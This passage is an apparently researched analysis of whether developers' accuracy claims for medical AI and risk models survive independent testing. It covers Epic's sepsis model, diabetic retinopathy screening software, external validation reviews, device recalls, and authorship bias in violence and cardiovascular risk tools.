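Epic's other defence was that patients did better at hospitals that used the model. In a statement to Becker's Hospital Review (*Accuracy of Epic's sepsis model faces scrutiny*), it cited a 44% reduction in the odds of dying from sepsis and antibiotics given about 40 minutes sooner. The 44% comes from Cull and colleagues, who compared patients before and after their hospital introduced the alert. Dutta and colleagues consider that study highly vulnerable to bias. It used billing codes to identify sepsis patients, and staff who look harder for sepsis also find milder cases,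 which lowers the death rate without saving anyone. Epic (2019) had earlier credited early identification with a 20% fall in mortality at Lee Health in Florida since 2015, but that period began years before the model's general release.

The MetroHealth hospital system in Cleveland produced better evidence in Epic's favour. Its physicians ran a randomised trial in the emergency department, and MetroHealth reports that patients received antibiotics faster and spent more days alive and out of hospital when staff could see the warnings. A few months after the Michigan study, Epic (2021) publicised the trial as a new independent study. The result is compatible with the low AUC at Michigan because the trial tested the alert together with the response of the doctors and pharmacists who received it, in an emergency department where patients have often not yet had any treatment. A model that is mediocre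 at ranking patients by risk may still be useful there. But the trial cannot support the accuracy figure that the Michigan researchers had disputed.

Epic and outside researchers also disagreed about how the model compared with SIRS, a simple checklist of signs such as fever and a fast heartbeat. Epic's director of nursing told Healthcare IT News that, in the company's initial analysis, the model had identified about 10% more septic patients than SIRS (*Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*). According to Becker's, researchers reported in 2023 that the model missed a higher share of cases than SIRS and was slower, although it was more accurate at higher thresholds. Epic answered that the researchers had not tested its updated model.

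### Version 1 at other hospitals

Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) report in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* that the AUC of version 1 ranges from 0.47 to 0.83 across the published tests. As described earlier, Kamran and colleagues got 0.47 using scores from before treatment, and Cull and colleagues got 0.83 using billing codes. The spread therefore reflects differences in method as well as between hospitals.

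Some of the variation does come from the patients. Researchers from Michigan, Oregon and Washington University compared the model's performance across nine hospitals and more than 800,000 encounters between 2020 and 2022. *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. The researchers suggest that sepsis may be hard to distinguish from the other problems of very sick patients. This distribution shift would have lowered the model's accuracy at a large academic hospital like Michigan's whatever definition Epic had used.

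A single hospital's patients can also change over time. When COVID-19 reached Michigan, nurses reported getting too many alerts, and the hospital switched them off in April 2020, according to *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*.

*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) tested version 1 in two county emergency departments in Houston, using 145,885 visits from 2023. It did not report an AUC. Counting only sepsis that began within six hours after an alert, the model had a sensitivity of 14.7% and a PPV of 7.6%. Counting sepsis at any point in the visit, the same alerts had a sensitivity of about 42% and a PPV of 31%. The second pair of figures includes alerts that came too late. In half of the sepsis cases with an alert, the patient already had sepsis when the alert appeared, and the median warning time was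 zero minutes.

### Version 2 at four health systems

Epic told Becker's that it began work on a new model in February 2021. Version 2 replaces the single formula with a large set of decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. Epic trained it to predict sepsis under the Sepsis-3 definition, which requires a suspected infection and signs that organs are failing. A hospital can retrain the model on data from its own past patients.

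In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested version 2 on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems. The researchers included Andrew Wong and Singh, who had reported the poor result for version 1, and Yasir Tarabichi, who led the favourable trial at MetroHealth. All four systems retrained the model locally before using it. The researchers set the alert threshold separately at each site so that the model caught 60% of the cases they counted.

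| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC, one score per encounter | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUC, before the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| AUC, every prediction, sepsis within 4 hours | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| PPV at 60% sensitivity | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis encounters excluded under the first-hour rule | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |
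| Sensitivity if the excluded cases count as missed | 42% | 51% | 54% | 48% |

Epic had reported an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86. The AUC was just below that range at Michigan, within it at Oregon, and above it at the other two. The model also lost little accuracy when the researchers counted only predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture. A similar restriction had reduced version 1's accuracy at Michigan to about chance.

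Epic's exact claim is hard to establish, however. Wong and colleagues report it as 0.83 to 0.86, citing a Microsoft Teams meeting with two Epic employees in February 2025. Dutta and colleagues report it as 0.84 to 0.88, citing a document that Epic provides to its customers. The difference is small and the outside results are close to both ranges, but a hospital cannot easily hold a vendor to a figure that the vendor never published.

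PPV remained low despite the better ranking. About three in four alerts were false at Oregon, and nearly seven in eight at Michigan. MetroHealth had the best AUC of the four but a lower PPV than Oregon, because only 1.8% of its counted encounters involved sepsis, versus 6.4% at Oregon. Epic had been open about this problem. According to Dutta and colleagues, the company's own tests gave a PPV of 14% to 20% at the same sensitivity.

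The exclusions in the table come from a recommendation by Epic. In internal tests, Epic had found that scores in the first hour were erratic for patients who did not yet have a complete blood count, a routine laboratory test, so it advised ignoring those scores. Wong and colleagues therefore left out patients who developed sepsis during that hour without a blood count, since the model had no usable score for them. This is reasonable for judging how good the model's scores are, but a hospital that wants to know how many of its sepsis patients the model will catch should count those patients as missed. The bottom row of the table shows the result of doing so, which is 60% multiplied by the share of sepsis cases that remained after the exclusions. At Michigan, the sensitivity drops to 42%.

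The live alerts may also have influenced the results. Sepsis-3 depends partly on whether staff order cultures and antibiotics, and an alert may prompt those orders, so the model could help create cases that it is then counted as predicting. Wong and colleagues found no significant change in sepsis rates after the switch to version 2, which makes a large effect less likely. Dutta and colleagues avoided the problem at the Mass General Brigham hospitals by running the model without showing its scores to clinicians, and still measured an AUC of 0.89 under Sepsis-3.

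### One model under three definitions

Dutta and colleagues also tested directly what happens to the accuracy figures when only the definition of sepsis changes. They ran version 2 on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham between March and August 2024, after training it on the hospitals' earlier patients. They then compared the same scores with three standard definitions that hospitals can calculate from their records:

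- Sepsis-3, the definition on which they had trained the model and the one that researchers use most.
- SEP-1, which Medicare uses to judge the quality of hospitals' care. It looks for general signs of inflammation along with organ failure.
- The CDC's Adult Sepsis Event, which public health officials use to track sepsis. It requires sustained antibiotic treatment as well as organ failure.

| Definition | Sepsis encounters | AUC | PPV at a balanced threshold |
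|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Sepsis Event | 3,881 | 0.85 | 5.9% |
| Sepsis-3 | 5,832 | 0.89 | 11.4% |
| SEP-1 | 2,366 | 0.94 | 6.8% |

The AUC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94 depending on the definition of sepsis, although the hospitals, patients and software stayed the same. A vendor that wanted to present the model favorably could quote 0.94 and a critic could quote 0.85, both using official definitions. Which definition gives the best result also depends on the measure. SEP-1 gives the highest AUC, but Sepsis-3 gives the highest PPV, partly because it counts more than twice as many encounters as sepsis.

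The mix of patients had an even larger effect. In about 68% of the encounters, the patient visited the emergency department and then went home. Few of these patients had sepsis, and most were easy to rank below the seriously ill. The AUC under Sepsis-3 was 0.89 overall but only 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department.

The two versions' results are hard to compare because the 2021 study covered hospitalized patients, while the 2026 tests at the four health systems also included people who came to the emergency department and went home. When Wong and colleagues ran version 1 on the 2026 patients, its AUC was between 0.65 and 0.84, not far from the range Epic originally claimed. The jump from 0.63 in 2021 to as much as 0.92 in 2026 therefore overstates how much the software improved. Version 2 still beat version 1 at every site and every threshold in the 2026 tests, but that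 comparison somewhat favours version 2, since the researchers judged both models by the definition of sepsis Epic had used to train version 2, and only version 2 had been retrained locally.

Dutta and colleagues conclude that the model did not get significantly worse when they kept only the scores from before clinicians recognised sepsis. This is slightly too generous to the model. Under Sepsis-3, the conclusion holds if recognition means an order for blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics, but the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they used the first lactate order instead. Version 2 still uses medications as inputs, so a hospital has good reason to repeat this test on its own patients.

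### Scoring patients or scoring predictions

Most of these AUCs use one score per patient, usually the highest before sepsis began or before the patient went home. But the model produces a new score every 15 minutes, and nurses have to respond to alerts as they come.

Tuttle and colleagues calculated the AUC in two ways for 31,951 hospitalizations at three hospitals near Boston in 2024. With one score per patient, version 2 of the model had an AUC of 0.86 and a PPV of 14.5%. When they checked each hour's score against whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the average AUC was 0.62 and the PPV was 4%, or about 24 false alerts for every true one. They also simulated muting alerts for eight hours after the first, a common way to reduce excess alerts that can also block a useful alert after an early false one. The AUC fell to 0.53.

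They give two main reasons why the per-patient method overstates the model's accuracy. For patients with sepsis, the method used only the eight hours before onset, which left out any earlier false alarms. Patients without sepsis had much shorter stays, with a median of 4.7 hours compared with 6.8 days for those with sepsis, so the model had less time to raise a false alarm about them.

Wong and colleagues also scored every prediction and got much better results than Tuttle and colleagues did, with AUCs of 0.75 to 0.86 for sepsis within four hours. Retraining may explain part of the difference, since Tuttle and colleagues tested the standard version of the model. Tuttle and colleagues also used a stricter method. They compared patients at the same hour of their stay and left out the first two hours, so the model's score wasn't raised by the fact that most sepsis begins soon after arrival.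 Even in Wong and colleagues' more favourable results, staff would have to evaluate between 24 and 69 alerts to find one patient who developed sepsis within four hours.

### Why one claim failed and the other held

Epic had a stake in both sets of figures, so the conflict of interest cannot by itself explain why only one set held up. Anyone who learned from version 1 to subtract 0.15 from every AUC Epic reported would have badly underrated version 2.

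The clearest difference is that Epic trained and tested version 2 under a definition that outside researchers also use. Local retraining may also have helped. Dutta and colleagues suggest it as a reason the model did not get worse at their hospitals. But it was probably not essential, because the standard version that Tuttle and colleagues tested reached 0.86 per patient without it.

The outside researchers also made several of the same choices as Epic. They used Sepsis-3, scored each patient once and, at the four health systems, followed Epic's advice on exclusions. Their agreement with Epic is good evidence that the company reported its results accurately. It is weaker evidence that the model works well on a ward, because any shared choice that inflated Epic's results would have inflated theirs too.

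Epic says it began work on version 2 four months before the 2021 study came out, so by its account the study did not prompt the new version. The criticism may still have influenced later work. By 2022 Epic also knew that hospitals would check its figures and publish what they found, so it had less to gain from inflating them. Two versions of one product are too few to show that the prospect of outside checks explains the difference between them.

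### Payments to hospitals and the continued use of version 1

In July 2021 the health news site STAT reported that Epic had paid health systems as much as $1 million for adopting its algorithms. The payments came from an "honor roll" programme that Epic started in 2017 to reward hospitals for a range of technical upgrades, according to *Epic pays hospitals that use its EHR algorithms, report finds* in Becker's Hospital Review. Epic said that hospitals in the programme had to use a model for the early prediction of sepsis, but that they could use another vendor's or their own instead of Epic's. Epic's model was the easiest way to meet the requirement because Epic did not charge for it.

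The programme was still running in 2026. *87 health systems named to Epic's 2026 Honor Roll, Gold Stars*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports a grant of $755,000 to FMOL Health in Louisiana, and Temple Health announced one of $418,000. The criteria that Becker's lists are broad categories such as infrastructure and population health, so it is unclear whether sepsis prediction is still a requirement. There is no sign that the money influenced any of the accuracy studies, but a hospital testing Epic's model may also be receiving grants from Epic, so it may not be fully disinterested.

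Many hospitals have not moved to version 2, the better model. Epic told Dutta and colleagues that 125 health care organizations were using version 1 and 78 were using version 2 in May 2025. Wong and colleagues report that by August 2025, 95 organizations with a total of 731 hospitals had version 2, and more than 100 organizations still ran version 1. Epic's figures do not show how many hospitals those organizations operate.

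## Independent tests of diagnostic AI

The Epic results concern one product from one vendor. Broader tests are possible for software that looks for disease in medical images, because outsiders can run many companies' products on the same set of images. Some of the largest tests of this kind concern diabetic retinopathy, diabetes-related damage to the blood vessels of the retina. It can cause blindness if doctors don't treat it in time, so health services regularly photograph the eyes of people with diabetes, and trained graders check the photographs. Several companies sell software that does part of this work by picking out patients with "referable" disease, meaning disease serious enough for a specialist to examine.

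### Seven systems tested on US veterans

Lee, Yanagihara and colleagues (2021), in *Multicenter, Head-to-Head, Real-World Validation Study*, tested seven systems on 311,604 images from 23,724 patients of the Veterans Affairs (VA) health service in Seattle and Atlanta. The VA kept control of the images. Each company sent a workstation loaded with a locked copy of its software, which ran without an internet connection and had no access to the VA graders' verdicts. The researchers invited 23 companies, and five completed the test. To encourage companies to take part, they agreed not to reveal which company had made which system.

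Sensitivity ranged from 51.0% to 85.9%. Specificity, the share of patients without referable disease whom the software correctly clears, ranged from 60.4% to 83.7%. Every system was already in clinical use somewhere or had a regulator's approval. Cleland, Tufail and colleagues (2025), in *Independent and openly reported head-to-head comparative validation studies of AI medical devices*, say that these results were worse than those the vendors had reported from in-house tests. The systems are anonymous, so readers cannot check this for each product.

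The comparison may also be unfair to the vendors. Many health systems refer patients only for moderate or worse retinopathy, but the VA refers patients with any retinopathy, and the study also counted unreadable photographs as referable. Of the 8,465 patient visits that VA graders marked as referable, 46% had unreadable photographs, 39% showed mild disease, and 15% showed moderate or worse disease. A system could miss half of these cases and still catch every patient with moderate disease. The companies had a fair chance, because they knew the VA's threshold in advance and could adjust their software to the VA's photographs, but a sensitivity of 51% on this test does not contradict a vendor's claim of 90% for moderate disease.

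Three eye specialists regraded the images from 735 visits without seeing the original grades. In the readable images, the VA graders had missed no patient with moderate or worse disease, and three of the seven systems did about as well. One of the other four missed about a quarter of the patients with proliferative retinopathy, the most advanced stage. The VA's low threshold cannot explain those misses, because a system set to flag any retinopathy should find the worst cases most easily.

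The systems also did better overall in Atlanta than in Seattle, though the software and the evaluators were the same. Staff in Atlanta routinely dilated patients' pupils and retook poor photographs. Graders could not read the photographs from 2.5% of visits there, compared with 16.2% in Seattle.

### Eight named systems in London

*Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy* (Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of eight systems on about 1.2 million images from 202,886 screening visits in North East London. The researchers invited 25 vendors, gave them 15 months to submit software to a secure server, and published the names of all 25. The health service supplied the images, and the researchers stored the human grades separately, where no vendor could see them. None of the systems had been trained on these images.

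| System | Sensitivity | Sensitivity with unreadable images counted as cases | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEC | 98.7% | 95.9% | 69.5% |
| EyeArt | 98.2% | 97.8% | 39.8% |
| EyeCheckup | 95.8% | 92.3% | 60.1% |
| OphtAI | 89.8% | 83.5% | 25.5% |
| DRISTi | 87.2% | 83.0% | 44.0% |
| Remidio | 87.0% | 80.3% | 19.1% |
| MONA | 84.2% | 75.2% | 13.5% |
| Retmarker | 83.7% | 78.5% | 24.6% |

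The screening programme expects its human graders to exceed 85% sensitivity and 80% specificity. Six systems meet the sensitivity standard, but only Remidio's meets both. Rudnicka and colleagues consider low specificity tolerable because they would use the software to decide which images a human grader looks at. A false alarm would take up the grader's time without sending the patient to hospital.

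The results support the vendors' claims about serious disease. Every system detected at least 95.8% of patients with proliferative retinopathy and at least 96.7% of those at the stage before it, matching or outperforming the programme's first-line human graders. The researchers had no commercial interest in any of the systems.

A vendor can still choose which of these figures to advertise. In the headline of its announcement, NEC Health said the study had validated its algorithm. NEC's system had the highest sensitivity of the eight, but it flagged 73.5% of all patients, so it would spare human graders only about a quarter of their work. MONA's system would spare them 77% but miss far more cases.

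The researchers also had to make choices that affect the scores. Their main results leave out visits with photographs that human graders could not read. Counting those visits as cases, as the VA study did, lowers MONA's sensitivity by nine percentage points and EyeArt's by less than one.

### Checking a vendor's claim

EyeArt, made by the US company Eyenuk, is one of the few products whose published claim can be compared with a named outside result. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Diabetic Retinopathy and Diabetic Macular Edema* reports that EyeArt had a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 88% in the clinical trial that preceded its FDA clearance. In London, its sensitivity was 98.2%, so the sensitivity claim held up in a very different population.

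EyeArt's specificity in London was only about 60%. Part of the difference arose because the London test counted a patient with mild retinopathy as a false alarm if the software flagged any sign of disease. Such patients made up about half of EyeArt's false alarms. But EyeArt also flagged 26% of patients with no retinopathy, more than twice the 12% implied by the trial's specificity. The alert threshold may explain some of this. Six of the eight systems had a second approved threshold, at which they raised fewer false alarms but caught fewer cases. A clinic worried about missed disease would have been right to trust the vendor's figure, but one budgeting for graders' time might have badly underestimated how much it needed.

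Eyenuk had also run a much larger study of its own, *The Value of Automated Diabetic Retinopathy Screening with the EyeArt System* (Bhaskaranand, Ramachandra and colleagues, 2019), which tested an earlier version of EyeArt on 101,710 consecutive visits to 404 primary care clinics. Some of its authors were Eyenuk staff. Lee and colleagues cite it as an example of studies that do not reflect real-world conditions because they leave out unreadable images, patients with other eye diseases, or both. A large sample does not correct for such exclusions.

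For some systems, it is unclear which figure to check. The same review gives a Google system a sensitivity of 90.3% and a specificity of 98.1%, while *A Roadmap for National Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Croatia* gives it a sensitivity of more than 96% and a specificity of more than 93%. Both pairs could be correct if they were measured at different thresholds.

### The same products on different patients

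The International Centre for Eye Health's *Comparing AI Models for Diabetic Retinopathy Detection* (2026) describes a test in Tanzania that also included three of the London products. Researchers led by the centre ran four named systems on 2,068 photographs of 689 people from a screening programme in Kilimanjaro. Graders from the English programme set the reference standard. In the figures below, both sensitivities include patients with unreadable images.

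| System | Sensitivity, London | Sensitivity, Kilimanjaro | Specificity, London | Specificity, Kilimanjaro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remidio | 80.3% | 93.7% | 80.9% | 70.3% |
| MONA | 75.2% | 89.5% | 86.5% | 76.8% |
| OphtAI | 83.5% | 83.9% | 74.5% | 79.0% |

Two products gained 13 or 14 points of sensitivity and lost about 10 points of specificity. OphtAI's sensitivity barely changed, so it went from the most sensitive of the three to the least. No vendor ran either test, so vendor bias in running them cannot explain the changes. The patients were very different, with referable disease in 55% of those in Kilimanjaro and about 12% of the London visits. The companies may also have supplied different versions or used different thresholds. The Tanzanian study was too small to pick a best system, but it suggests that a ten-point gap between a vendor's figure and a hospital's can arise without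 exaggeration.

### The vendors that stayed away

Eighteen of the 23 companies that Lee and colleagues approached did not complete the test, and 17 of the 25 invited to the London test did not take part. For the Tanzanian test, the researchers identified 26 systems and were left with four that met their criteria and whose makers agreed to open publication. Rudnicka and colleagues acknowledge that some vendors may have declined because they feared poor results, and that those who volunteered may have built their systems on data from patients similar to London's. Either would make the published results look better than those of the market as a whole.

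A refusal is weak evidence about any one product, though, because taking part takes staff time and a company may have no plans to sell in the country concerned. The prospect of being named doesn't explain every decision either. AirDoc and Retina-AI Health joined the anonymous US test but not the London one, which named its participants, while Remidio joined the London test but not the US one.

Some well-known systems are missing from these tests. IDx-DR was the first AI device that the FDA authorised to detect diabetic retinopathy autonomously. According to the Croatian roadmap, it had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7% in its main trial of 900 people. Its maker and Google received invitations to both the US and London tests but took part in neither. Their figures may well be accurate, but these tests do not check them.

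The outside evaluators are also a small group. Aaron Lee, who led the US study, also co-wrote the London study, and several of that study's authors wrote the 2025 commentary with Charles Cleland, first author of the Tanzanian study. They are independent of the vendors whose products they tested, but have publicly argued that tests like theirs should become the norm.

### How much accuracy models lose on new data

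Head-to-head tests cover few products, but *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022) reviewed 83 external validation studies of image-reading algorithms. More than 80% of the 86 algorithms did worse on the external data, and 24% did substantially worse, according to AuntMinnie's *How generalizable are radiology AI algorithms?*

A review of models that predict acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, gives a better idea of the size of such drops. In *Artificial intelligence models for predicting acute kidney injury*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) found 47 studies of intensive care patients, 14 of them with external validation. Nine of those 14 allow 12 direct comparisons between an internal and an external AUC. The median drop was about 0.06, and the largest was 0.13, from 0.79 to 0.66. One model's AUC rose by 0.01.

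Shi and colleagues included only papers by a model's own developers, so the developers reported both figures in each comparison. A switch from a friendly evaluator to a hostile one therefore cannot explain the drops. If anything, the developers had a reason to make the drops look small. An AUC 0.06 below the developer's figure at a hospital is a drop that developers commonly find when they test their own models elsewhere. The gap of 0.13 to 0.20 for Epic's first sepsis model was at or beyond the top of this range.

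Selecting the best of several models could still explain part of the drops. In 37 of the 47 studies, the developers built several models to compare, and Shi and colleagues recorded the AUC of the best one.

Most developers never report an external test at all.

| Review | Studies | Studies with external validation |
|---|---|---|
| Deep learning in radiology, 2015–2019 | 535 | 77 |
| Acute kidney injury in intensive care | 47 | 14 |
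| Chronic kidney disease | 169 | 21 |
| Aortic dissection (a tear in the body's main artery) | 40 | 5 or 7 |

The radiology figures come from *Radiology artificial intelligence*, a review of methods in the field. For chronic kidney disease, Suleiman, Garba and colleagues (2026) reviewed 169 studies in *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction*. They counted 17 that tested a model at another place or institution and four that used an independent outside cohort. They rated 164 of the studies at high risk of bias in model evaluation. "Bias" here means weaknesses in method, such as poor handling of the data, which can occur without any conflict of interest.

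In *Machine learning approaches for risk prediction in aortic dissection*, Mao, Liu and colleagues (2026) give the number of externally validated studies as five in one place and seven in another. They calculated an average AUC of 0.89 for predicting early death, but where a study offered several models, they used internal validation results. They call the high figures in this literature "likely optimistic estimates".

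If developers hold back poor external results, as Collins and colleagues suspect, the 80% in the radiology review may be too low for algorithms in general.

### Who produces the evidence on products already on sale

Many of the models in these reviews never became products. Companies selling software in Europe must give regulators clinical evidence, but the regulators do not publish it, so buyers depend heavily on journal articles. Van Leeuwen, Schalekamp and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, searched for articles on 100 products that European hospitals could buy in 2020. They found none for 64 products and 237 for the other 36. They classed an article as independent if the vendor had neither helped to fund it nor supplied an author, and 116 of the 237 (49%) met that definition.

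Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, repeated the exercise for 173 products on sale in March 2023. The share of products without any peer-reviewed article had fallen sharply, to 34%. Of the 421 newly included articles, 188 (45%) were independent, and vendors had helped to fund or write the rest. The independent share had previously been 49%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

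Independent studies may also cover only some products. *Commercially available artificial intelligence tools for fracture detection* found independent peer-reviewed publications for seven of 21 products. For most of the 21, the evidence came from the vendor's submission for certification.

These counts don't compare the results that vendors and outsiders reported. A vendor-funded trial may be better designed than an independent one, and it may be a trial that nobody else would fund. Finding out whether developers' studies report better results requires matching them with independent studies of the same tool.

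### Recalls of devices without clinical validation

Recalls offer a different kind of check by showing which products had problems after going on sale. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) examined 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* reports that 60 of them, about 6%, had a total of 182 recall events. The most common causes were diagnostic or measurement errors, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation.

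Devices with no clinical validation were more likely to be recalled, according to MedTech Dive. Tinglong Dai of Johns Hopkins University, one of the researchers, told the publication that the "vast majority" of recalled devices had not gone through clinical trials. The difference in recall rates is better evidence than Dai's statement, which by itself doesn't show whether recalled devices lacked trials more often than other devices did.

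That difference still does not show that skipping validation caused the recalls. Devices with and without validation may do different jobs, and some kinds of device may fail more often however carefully the maker tests them. TechTarget reports that most of the recalls involved publicly traded companies. Investors may be pressing those companies to launch early, or the companies may have more customers to notice a fault. A recall also requires somebody to detect the problem, so an inaccurate device that no hospital monitors could stay on the market with no recalls. The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it "is not able to confirm" the study's numbers.

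## Comparing developers' results with other researchers' results

If a stake in the result biases evaluations, studies by a tool's developers should report better performance than other researchers' studies of the same tool. Researchers have looked for this authorship effect in violence prediction tools, medical risk models and statistical software, and found differences ranging from barely measurable to very large. Most of these tools are simpler than today's AI products, but they have been in use long enough for both their developers and outsiders to test them.

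### Tools for predicting violence

Prisons and psychiatric hospitals use risk assessment tools to help decide whom to detain or release. Some tools add up points for facts about a person. Others give a clinician a list of factors to consider before judging the risk to be low, moderate or high. A tool's designers can earn money from manuals, training courses and expert testimony, and favorable study results also help their careers.

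*Authorship Bias in Violence Risk Assessment* (Singh, Grann and Fazel, 2013) compared designers' studies of the nine most commonly used tools with independent studies. It covered 104 samples from 83 studies, with 30,165 people in total, 31% of whom went on to offend.

They measured accuracy with the diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds that a tool flags someone who later offends, divided by the odds that it flags someone who does not. A useless tool has a ratio of 1. The sepsis tool in the earlier example flagged 42 patients with sepsis and missed 28, which gives odds of 1.5. It flagged 93 patients without sepsis and cleared 837, which gives odds of 0.11. Its ratio is 13.5.

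In the violence studies, the ratio was 6.22 when a designer was among the authors (95% confidence interval 4.68 to 8.26) and 3.08 when none was (2.45 to 3.88). If a tool flags half of the people who never offend, it catches 75% of those who do at a ratio of 3.08 and 86% at a ratio of 6.22, so the doubled ratio does not mean that the tools caught twice as many offenders in the designers' studies. If each ratio held at every threshold, the AUCs would be about 0.68 and 0.77.

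Designers' studies supplied only 12 of the 104 samples in the comparison, and they covered a different mix of tools from the independent studies. Three of the nine tools had no designers' study, and those three account for 37 of the 92 independent samples. One of them, the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, is a personality measure that its designers did not intend as a risk tool. Some of the gap between designers' and independent results may therefore reflect differences between tools. Singh and colleagues could not compare results tool by tool, because designers had contributed at most three samples for any one tool. Designers reported better results within each of the two broad types of tool, but neither difference was statistically significant.

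The result also depends on how the researchers treated moderate risk ratings. In the main analysis, they counted a moderate rating as a prediction of offending. When they grouped moderate with low risk instead, the gap shrank and was no longer significant (p = 0.31). Adjusting for the type of offence and for the age and ethnicity of the sample slightly increased the estimated gap but made the estimate less certain, leaving a borderline result (p = 0.08).

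Translators often have a kind of ownership of a tool in their own country, so they may also have a stake in its success. But when Singh and colleagues counted translators as designers, the ratio for the interested group fell from 6.22 to 4.45, and the difference from independent studies was no longer significant. Translators may have less to gain than designers, or the designers' better results may have been caused by something other than their stake in the tool.

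Designers might, for example, train their assessors more thoroughly, or test a tool on the kind of people they built it for. The review found no sign that training or agreement between assessors explained the gap, but training was reported for only 36% of the samples, and agreement was checked for only 54%.

Of the 83 studies, 25 had a designer or translator as an author. None of the 25 included a statement disclosing this as a conflict of interest, though six of the 16 journals involved asked for such disclosures in their instructions to authors. Some authors may have disclosed the conflict to a journal that chose not to print the disclosure.

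### An earlier dispute over the same tools

Researchers had already argued about whether this effect existed. As Singh and colleagues recount, Blair, Marcus and Boccaccini (2008) reviewed three tools that use fixed scoring. The correlation between the tools' scores and later offending was 0.37 in studies by a tool's authors and 0.28 in independent studies. But the review included only published studies, some of which had overlapping samples, so it may have counted the same people more than once.

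Harris, Rice and Quinsey (2010) repeated the analysis for the two of the three tools that they had co-written. They added unpublished studies, removed the overlaps and found similar AUCs in both groups. They had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but both changes improved the analysis. But their reply included no statistical test to support it. In a 2008 master's thesis supervised by designers of other well-known tools, Guy also found no effect. Guy based this on the overlap between the two groups' confidence intervals, which can occur even when the difference between the groups is significant.

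Singh and colleagues also object that the AUC overstates how well these tools perform. This criticism is less convincing, since an overly generous measure would inflate the results of both groups of studies. For their own review, they covered more tools, included unpublished work, excluded overlapping samples and ran formal tests. It is the best of the four reviews, but its 12 designers' samples are too few for a firm conclusion.

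### Medical risk models

Medical risk models allow a cleaner comparison because they are usually formulas, whose results depend less on the skill of the person applying them. *External validation of new risk prediction models is infrequent* (2015) followed up 127 newly published models. Only 32 of them later had an external validation, and 22 had one by entirely different authors. The median AUC fell by 0.04 when the original and later studies shared authors and by 0.05 when they did not. On these figures, most of the drop occurs even when a model's own developers help run the later test.

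A larger analysis found a bigger difference. Tufts University keeps a registry of models that predict outcomes in cardiovascular disease, and researchers searched for every external validation of its 1,382 models. They found 2,030 validations, but none for 58% of the models. The median AUC was 0.77 in the original studies and 0.73 in the external validations.

The Tufts researchers reported each drop as a share of the model's advantage over guessing. A model with an AUC of 0.77 has an advantage of 0.27 over the 0.5 of guessing. If its AUC falls to 0.73, it has lost 0.04 of that 0.27, or 15%. (The median loss across all the validations was 11.1%, because the median of many individual losses differs from the loss between two medians.)

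On this scale, validations in the same paper as the new model were 9.8 percentage points better than validations in separate papers by entirely different authors (95% confidence interval 5.4 to 14.2). For a model with an original AUC of 0.77, the difference in AUC is about 0.026. This is larger than the 0.01 in the 2015 review, but far smaller than readers may think if they take "9.8% higher" as a change in the AUC itself.

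How closely the patients in each validation resembled those in the original study mattered at least as much. Clinicians judged this from details such as where, when and with what procedure the patients were treated.

| Similarity of patients | Share of validations | Median loss of advantage | Equivalent fall from an AUC of 0.77 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closely related | 7% | 3.7% | 0.01 |
| Related | 51% | 9.0% | 0.02 |
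| Distantly related | 42% | 17.2% | 0.05 |

A single model's performance could also vary widely between hospitals. Across 94 tests of the Logistic EuroSCORE, which predicts deaths after heart surgery, the AUC ranged from 0.48 to 0.90. An authorship effect of 0.01 or 0.03 would be impossible to detect in any one of those tests.

The analysis does not show that authorship alone explains the 9.8-point difference, because the two groups of validations differed in both author and paper. Developers validated their models in the original papers, while other researchers validated them in different papers. Separating the two effects would require a figure for developers who validated their model in a later paper, and the analysis does not give one.

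Validation results published in the same paper as the model could look better for reasons other than the developers' temptation to rework the model or hold back a weak result. An editor may reject a paper if its validation fails, and the second set of patients may come from a partner hospital that records its data in much the same way.

The 2015 review partly fills the gap because it covered validations published after the original study. When developers tested their model again in a later paper, it lost nearly as much accuracy as when other researchers tested it. Together, the two analyses suggest that much of the developers' advantage comes from what happens before the first paper appears, and less from how they behave when they retest the model. This reading is tentative because the two analyses covered different models.

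### Who counts as independent

Both analyses count researchers as outsiders if none of them was an author on the original study. This definition is loose, because a developer's former colleague or co-author on other papers would qualify. Ban, Stevens and Perera (2018) applied a stricter definition in *Predictors for independent external validation of cardiovascular risk clinical prediction rules*. They also excluded anyone who had ever published with the developers, and they checked affiliations, funding and acknowledgements for other ties.

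Of the 125 models for heart and artery disease in the study, 33 had a validation that shared no author with the developers' paper. For four of these, the only such validations came from the developers' past co-authors, leaving 29 with a fully independent test. It took about ten years after publication for a quarter of the models to get a fully independent test. If some of the "different authors" in the other two analyses were friends of the developers, those analyses may understate the effect of shared authorship.

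Independent researchers also choose which models to test. Ban and colleagues found that they were more likely to validate models built on larger samples, published in more prominent journals and described fully enough for others to use. Such models may perform better than average when validated. If so, developers' validations would cover weaker models, which would again make the authorship effect look smaller than it is.

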